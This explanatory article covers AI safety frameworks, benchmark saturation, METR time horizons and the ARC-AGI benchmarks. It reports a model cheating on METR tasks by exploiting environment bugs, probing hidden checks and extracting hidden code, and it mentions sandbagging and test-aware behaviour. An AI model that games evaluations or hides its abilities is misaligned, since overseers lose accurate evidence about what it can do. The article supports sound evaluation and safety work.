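# What happens to AI safety frameworks when a headline AGI benchmark is saturated

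## Benchmarks, safety frameworks and the link between them

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it will have in place when a model acquires them. Most leading AI developers have published one since 2023. They rely largely on tests to find out whether a model has such an ability, and tests have quickly been becoming too easy for new models. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score rose from under 1% in spring 2026 to about 100% by autumn. But solving puzzles is very different from building weapons, and whether this result matters to a safety framework depends on how the framework's commitments are tied to test results.

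### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, mentions multiple-choice questions, software problems and office work in simulated workplaces. An answer key is enough to score multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses automatic checks on the repaired program. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it got right.

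A model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. A language model by itself takes in text or images and returns an output. To play a game or attack a practice network, it needs a program that passes along the current state, keeps notes between steps and carries out commands. The same model may score much higher with a better memory, so a score measures the model and harness together.

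A human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks, helps readers interpret a model's score, but the interpretation depends a good deal on which people are tested. A model's score of 40% on a biology test would look poor compared with specialists who average 70%, but worrying compared with students who average 20% with a search engine.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. The scores also no longer put an upper limit on the models' ability, because a model that gets 98% could be slightly or vastly better than the questions demand. The benchmark's makers may then replace it with a harder test, called a successor benchmark.

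### Headline benchmarks and hazard tests

A headline benchmark is one that the press and AI companies treat as a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the range of human abilities. ARC-AGI is an example. Definitions of AGI differ, so anyone who claims that a model has reached it should say whose definition they are using.

A hazard test is narrower than an AGI benchmark because it evaluates one dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automating AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a range of these tests, based on practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body. The least demanding are automated question sets, such as WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology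 research. A bottleneck assessment takes more thought, because experts must identify the step that stops most would-be attackers before testers can check whether the model gets people past it. The most demanding test is a simulation, in which novices attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without.

The two categories overlap in practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers also look at general knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA when they assess hazards, because general ability tends to correlate with ability in specialised fields. A developer may argue that a new model is safe enough because it scores consistently below an older model already judged safe. That argument doesn't work on a saturated benchmark, because if both models score 97%, their scores don't show that the new one is less capable.

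### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first company framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). (METR was then called ARC Evals, a name unrelated to ARC-AGI.) Under such a policy, a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle and the conditions under which it would stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR expected such voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

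These policies centre on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI can sign the same text. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect protections soon, while those who think such models will never arrive can expect to do little more than some testing.

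At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In December 2025, METR's index of published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no framework for Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four other Seoul signatories. The promises are also becoming legal duties. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, followed in 2025 by a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The passage of the code that METR quotes calls for measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to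 publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

### Four links

A safety framework starts with a feared harm and sets out a capability threshold, the tests that show whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards that follow. The Carnegie Endowment works through one example, the fear that an AI could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, enabling many more people to make them.

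The company derives a capability threshold from that harm, which is the level of real-world ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie example, a model reaches this threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The company then needs to know whether its model has reached the capability threshold. A decisive experiment would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so they usually use a set of questions strictly easier than the real task. Because the tests are easier, and because a model's ability can grow between rounds of testing, a company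 may set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. If a model reaches this test score, the company assesses it more closely.

Safeguards are the protections the framework requires. Misuse filters and monitoring keep users from getting dangerous help from the model. Securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, matters as much because anyone who steals them can remove the other safeguards.

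Much of this chain depends on judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Thresholds that sound alike can also measure different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattack concerns added expected harm, while OpenAI's concerns what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

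### An invented model goes through the chain

Suppose a company has a model called Larch and a hazard test of 200 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Biology students with a search engine average 30%, and working virologists average 60%. The company sets its alert threshold at 45%.

Larch scores 22%. Before drawing conclusions, the testers try to raise that score by using a version of Larch that does not refuse dangerous questions, giving it a search tool and more time to reason, and rewording the prompts. Their best result is 31%. If Larch cannot diagnose a failed procedure better than a student can, it is a poor substitute for an expert adviser, and the company has some grounds for ruling out the dangerous ability. Ruling out an ability means showing that a model lacks it, usually by showing that it fails at tasks easier than the real one. The company puts Larch on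 sale with ordinary protections.

After another year and more training, Larch scores 74%. The company can no longer use the benchmark to argue that Larch is safe, but the score doesn't prove that Larch can coach an amateur to a working weapon. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, or the advice may be excellent but amateurs may lack the lab skills to use it. The company can pay for a trial with real novices, which might take months, or it can treat Larch as if it had crossed the threshold and bring in the stronger safeguards now, or it can do both. If it releases Larch on the old terms, it needs other evidence that Larch lacks the ability.

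Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers either had early-warning alerts from new models or could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold, and that they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

### Why the chain leans on failure

A simple risk model makes the asymmetry clearer. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

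expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. A benchmark score is a stand-in for the model's ability, which bears mainly on P and perhaps on N. It contains no information about how many people want to carry out an attack. Where an attack has several stages and all of them must succeed, P is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

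Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stages before it. The product of these probabilities can't exceed the smallest one, so a low chance at one necessary stage limits the chance of the whole attack, however much a model helps with the others. For example, an amateur without help might have a 1% chance of getting through the hardest stage of a four-stage attack. If a model raises the chance at each of the other three stages to 90% but doesn't help with the hardest, the whole attack succeeds about 0.7% of the time.

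An excellent test result at one stage does not guarantee that the whole attack will succeed. If the model raises the success rate of the hard stage to 90% and the other three stages also succeed 90% of the time each, the attack works about 66% of the time. If the other three each succeed 10% of the time, it works less than 0.1% of the time.

However, one condition of the argument from failure is that the stage is necessary. Anterola and colleagues treat the first break-in to a computer network differently, because an attacker can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If these routes succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of entry is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A model that is very bad at exploiting software flaws may still get its user in by writing good phishing emails, so failure on a single test rules out very little.

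The other condition is that testing drew out the model's full capabilities. A low score may reflect refusal, clumsy prompting or a missing tool. The Frontier Model Forum adds sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. All of these make a model look safer than it is. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which seems low given how much of the reasoning depends on it.

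### Three ways a benchmark enters a commitment

A company can make a benchmark score the trigger itself, by promising to take a specific action when a model reaches a given score. This is unusual. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. One advantage is that outsiders can check whether the condition has been met, if the benchmark is public. But the promise is only as good as the match between the score and the danger, and once every new model reaches the threshold, it no longer separates models that need more protection from those that do not.

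More often, the company describes its threshold in words and treats scores as evidence of whether a model has crossed it. Microsoft says it does this because qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. When models saturate one of the tests, the commitment still applies, but the company loses one way of showing that its model is below the threshold. Companies often use internal tests, and Anterola and colleagues note that this makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment of AI companies, found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

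Finally, a benchmark may serve only as public context. The company prints the score in its launch announcement and newspapers repeat it, but no clause of the framework depends on it. Headline benchmarks are usually in this position, so saturating one does not trigger any safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum treats general benchmarks as early indicators that can pick up jumps in ability which specialised tests miss, so a sudden rise on one is still a good reason to run the hazard tests again, even if the framework does not require it.

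## How a benchmark stops giving information

As models improve, headline benchmarks and hazard tests lose their value in the same way. Item-response theory, which statisticians developed for school and entrance examinations, describes this loss mathematically and applies to AI models with little change.

### Ability, difficulty and the S-curve

Item-response theory puts the ability of a test-taker and the difficulty of a task on a single scale. The chance that a model passes a given task is then

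P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the probability of a pass, exp is the exponential function, and ability is a number assigned to the model and its harness together. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a model would pass the task half the time. The positive constant a sets how sharply P rises around that level.

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes 50% of the time. A model two units above the task's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and one four units above it passes 98.2%. Another four units raise the pass rate only to 99.97%. The curve is S-shaped, and models that have saturated a benchmark are on its flat upper end, where big differences in ability barely change the score.

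The loss can be calculated. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), which is how fast the pass rate changes with ability. A single pass-or-fail result also varies by chance, with variance P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information in one result as the slope squared divided by the variance:

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

For tasks with the same discrimination a, the information each task gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model passes. This peaks at 0.25 when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a 90% pass rate and to 0.0196 at 98%, about a thirteenth of the peak. A benchmark of 120 tasks that a model passes half the time therefore measures its ability about as precisely as a benchmark of 1,500 tasks that it passes 98% of the time.

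Suppose a model passes all 120 tasks on a benchmark. Its true failure rate on tasks of this kind may still be about 2.5%, because a model with that failure rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 120. The perfect score therefore puts a lower limit on the model's ability, about 3.7 units above the difficulty of the tasks if a = 1, but no upper limit. A model with a true pass rate of 99.9% would get a perfect score 89% of the time, and a still better model would get one almost every time, so the ability that best fits the result is infinite.

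If a model instead fails all 120 tasks, its true pass rate is probably below 2.5%. This puts an upper limit on its ability but doesn't show how weak it is. Developers hope for this result on a hazard test, because ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper limit. A saturated benchmark gives only a lower limit, which is of little use in arguing that a model is safe.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so they stop giving information gradually. As models improve, nearly all the information comes from the hardest tasks, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks may in effect have only a dozen that still distinguish between models.

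### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen largely from those that developers cite when they release models. For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance alone might produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

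saturation index = exp(−R²)

The scores of the first and fifth models are s₁ and s₅, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The index runs from 0 to 1. On a benchmark of 400 questions, top scores of 95% and 92% give an index of about 0.86, while 95% and 80% give about 0.11. (The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating.)

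Akhtar and colleagues class saturation as high or very high when a benchmark's index is 0.7 or more. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks, or about half, met that threshold, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. That share is rough because the classes depend on how many models are included. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class.

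The index also measures only whether a benchmark can still rank the top models, not whether it can still show an upper limit on their ability. If the five best models all score about 40%, the index is high because the scores can't rank them, yet the benchmark still shows that limit. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation. The distinction matters to developers because a hazard test on which every leading model scores 20% can still help rule out dangerous capabilities, even though it can't rank the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly treats the result as evidence that the top models' scores are close together, and not as a fixed score at which a benchmark becomes saturated. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical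 tests to compare results. Many published differences between leading models may therefore be noise.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, a modest trend that was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Larger tests are still useful in practice because they can separate models that smaller ones cannot.

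Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. The sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because developers who know what a test is like can train on similar tasks, even if secrecy stops the model from memorising the answers. Expert-written benchmarks did resist saturation better than others of similar age.

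Hazard tests have saturated too. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in lab instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. OpenAI was using LAB-Bench to assess biological capabilities, so this inexpensive way of showing that a model was less able than an expert worked for about two months.

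### A vanishing upper limit: METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon measurements show this happening on a test of general autonomy, and in unusual detail because METR publishes its error bars. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate, using human time as the measure of difficulty. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

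To locate that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the falling part of the curve lies beyond the data, so very different curves fit almost equally well. METR's estimates since December 2025 have had this problem.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
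| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | upper limit near 60 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | unreliable above 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 h | beyond the reliable range |

In its January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) wrote that the error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction and were widening as the suite began to saturate. That month METR (2026) released a larger suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, which narrowed the error bars for recent models. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 80% of its tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos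 Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted those attempts. When METR discarded them, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an evaluation meant to provide independent evidence relied partly on the developer's own.

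By autumn METR had moved further from the suite. In September it judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above the previous model. That judgement, published in November (METR, 2026), rested mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed later in November as METR's next update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Failures like these restore some upper limit, but only for that kind of work, and grading the work takes expert judgement that no automatic check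 can replace.

The horizon figures were less exact than they looked even before the suite saturated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curves for 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute human tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would matter less to forecasters, who rely on the trend, than to safety teams, who need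 to know where a particular model stands.

### Different routes to a high score

A model may get a high score because it has become more capable. In that case, it may also have become more dangerous, by an amount that a saturated test can't measure. High scores can also have other causes, which call for different responses.

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble the test. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, argues that a score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the benchmark for that system. The same score can justify different conclusions about two models with different training histories. On this view, saturation is evidence about whether the test is still valid for the models being tested, as well as a sign that a harder test is needed. Schmon illustrates the argument with the well-known benchmarks MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic) and HumanEval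 (programming), and proposes that benchmark papers include a short report stating their assumptions.

This argument is less reassuring for a hazard test, because the closer a test is to the feared harm, the less it matters that the developer trained for it. Training on puzzles may teach a model little beyond puzzles, but a model trained on hundreds of questions about failed virology procedures may well have become better at diagnosing those failures.

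If a benchmark's answers leak, a model can repeat them without having any of the skill being tested, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. Testers can check for a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls.

A better harness raises a model's score without changing the model, and the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 results centres on this effect. For safety purposes, the higher score is usually the one to use. If better memory and tools let the model carry out an attack, anyone who builds that harness can use the model to do so, and an earlier test with a poor harness was falsely reassuring.

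GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't fit neatly into any of these. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Such cheating is poor evidence that the model could do the assigned work. But the ability to get around restrictions in a computer system is also worrying, and METR reported the behaviour as an undesirable tendency in its own right.

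Mistakes in the answer key can push a score either way. An automatic check that is too lenient passes bad work, while one that is too strict fails good work and makes scores level off below 100% for reasons unrelated to the models. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the programming benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. On a hazard test, failing good work is the more dangerous error, because a developer could mistake a flaw in the test for a limit on the model. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, an honest expert should get about 95%, so a model that gets 99% has probably seen the key.

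Leaks, lenient checks and narrow training all inflate scores, so they tend to cause false alarms. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary safeguards, which is much less harmful than missing a real danger. So it makes sense to treat a high score on a hazard test as real until new evidence shows it was inflated, and to be suspicious of a developer that blames contamination without testing for it.

### Saturated on one try, unsaturated on sixteen

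Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on what counts as a pass. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of leading models got it wrong, and a family only if at least three out of four people solved its original question. They then ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

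The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, which looks like saturation. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by estimating how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 tries in all. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on single tries became much larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first and 29.4 on the second, with refusals accounting for 4.4 points of its shortfall.

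Some of this is arithmetic, since requiring 16 successes in a row lowers a score. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed on all 16 only 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions it got right only some of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

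Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but they were not asked to repeat the exercise 16 times, so the 86% doesn't show that people are more reliable. The failure rates also come from questions selected because models had failed them, so they don't apply to everyday work.

Scoring for consistency separates the leading models again, which helps anyone choosing one for a job where errors are serious. It does not bring back an upper limit on what they can do, because all five had effectively a 100% chance of at least one success in 16 tries at a family. A developer trying to rule out a danger has to use the figure that matches the attack. Someone using a model to break into a network can often try again after a failure, so one success in 16 may be enough. Someone following a model's advice through months of laboratory work may get only a few attempts and be unable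 to tell which step went wrong, so consistency matters much more.

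## How the three ARC-AGI benchmarks were beaten

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are sets of puzzles that people can solve without special training but that were at first very hard for AI models. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019, with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the series. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they can. Because that gap shrinks as models improve, the foundation expects to replace each benchmark. The first lasted five years, the second no more than 15 months and the third just over five months.

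### ARC-AGI-1: five slow years, then o3

An ARC-AGI-1 task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, each pair consisting of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts. In one public task, the inputs contain green outlines on a black background, and in the outputs every area enclosed by green is yellow. The rules need only ideas that young children have, such as what an object is, what "inside" means and how to count. Every task has a different rule, so memorising solved tasks doesn't help much.

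*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. A larger panel averaged 64% on the first version's public tasks, according to results ARC Prize (2025) published when it launched the second version. "Human level" on this benchmark could therefore mean 64% or 97–98%.

Computers improved slowly. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The 2024 contest winner reached 53.5% by continuing to train a model on each task's own examples. On 20 December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained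 o3 on the public training tasks, which the benchmark's makers provide to teach the format.

The higher score passed the 85% that ARC Prize required for its Grand Prize, but o3 could not win because the contest runs offline on limited hardware and entrants must publish their code. Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". According to the technical paper, the increase came from o3 reasoning as it answered. Earlier language models mostly recombined patterns from their training data, while o3 could adapt somewhat to a task it had never seen.

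Chollet also thought the benchmark was nearly saturated. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, one reason was that much cheaper methods, some relying on brute force, were reaching 81% on the private tasks. If search alone can get that far, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet's warning that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI". The paper adds the objection that, unlike many real problems, every task has a single correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits the examples.

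### ARC-AGI-2: harder puzzles in the same format

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The new benchmark kept the coloured grids but removed every evaluation task that entrants had solved in the 2020 contest, because brute-force search could solve those tasks. The new tasks combine several rules, or have rules that change with context. In one kind, the solver has to treat small shapes as symbols that indicate the colours of larger ones. People take about five minutes on an average task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

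The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is usually given as 100% because ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average participant scored 60%, so a model at 80% would be well above a typical person.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, language models without reasoning scored 0% on it. ARC Prize estimated that an early version of o3 would score 4%, at about $200 a task, and the version OpenAI released in spring 2025 scored 3%. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%. Late that year, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by building a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, but this also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. Leading models later beat that score without such a harness. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June 2026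 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

Small teams were not far behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. An entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard ran an openly available model for up to 12 hours on four GPUs, without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes the result to many separate improvements in design and training.

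Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much training on similar puzzles had raised scores, or tell whether it was deliberate. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material. A developer could go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The high scores show that models are good at this type of puzzle, but they are weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar problems, which the benchmark was meant to test.

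### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

For the third version, released on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with 135 short games. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. In the game cd82, for example, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to recreate a pattern shown in the top-left corner. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

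ARC Prize also tried to make training on similar games less useful. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and it made the private ones harder and gave them different mechanics.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each completed level, it is roughly

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. (In practice ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where it would get 4%.) Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, which can offset a weaker level, but no game can score above 100%.

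To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. "Humans score 100%" therefore again means that every game is solvable. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player, who is somewhat better than a typical person.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score in the technical paper, at 0.50%. Scores were no better in May, when GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to see why. The models often recognized what a key did but not how to use it to win. By its sixth action in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified one key that turned the container and another that dipped it, but it never combined them into a plan.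 Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next.

In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The scoring rule probably made the rise look more abrupt than it was, because a model that half understands a game scores almost nothing. It may win only the first level, or finish several levels but waste so many actions that it gets little credit for them.

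The models also seemed able to do more than their official scores suggested. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) described a harness called Schema, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema and 13% without it. This suggested that something other than reasoning ability was holding the official scores down, though it did not show that Sol could beat the private games, because the public ones are easier and anyone can tune a harness to them.

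### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In early September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down, and the rest of the model's reasoning is lost before the next move. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress the history when the conversation gets too long.

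Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. For this model, remembering earlier reasoning mattered far more than extra thinking before each move. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

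*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that news outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. But the title overstates the harness's role. According to ARC Prize, the adapter manages the model's memory and supplies no strategy for the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules.

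ARC Prize had originally refused to use harnesses on its official leaderboard because it was concerned that people would build their own knowledge of the games into the software. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. That concern applies much less to a general memory feature that OpenAI offers for all kinds of work. The technical paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products.

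With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they won. It found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned a game's mechanics. Astra met the technical paper's definition of beating the benchmark, which was to match human action efficiency on private games seen for the first time.

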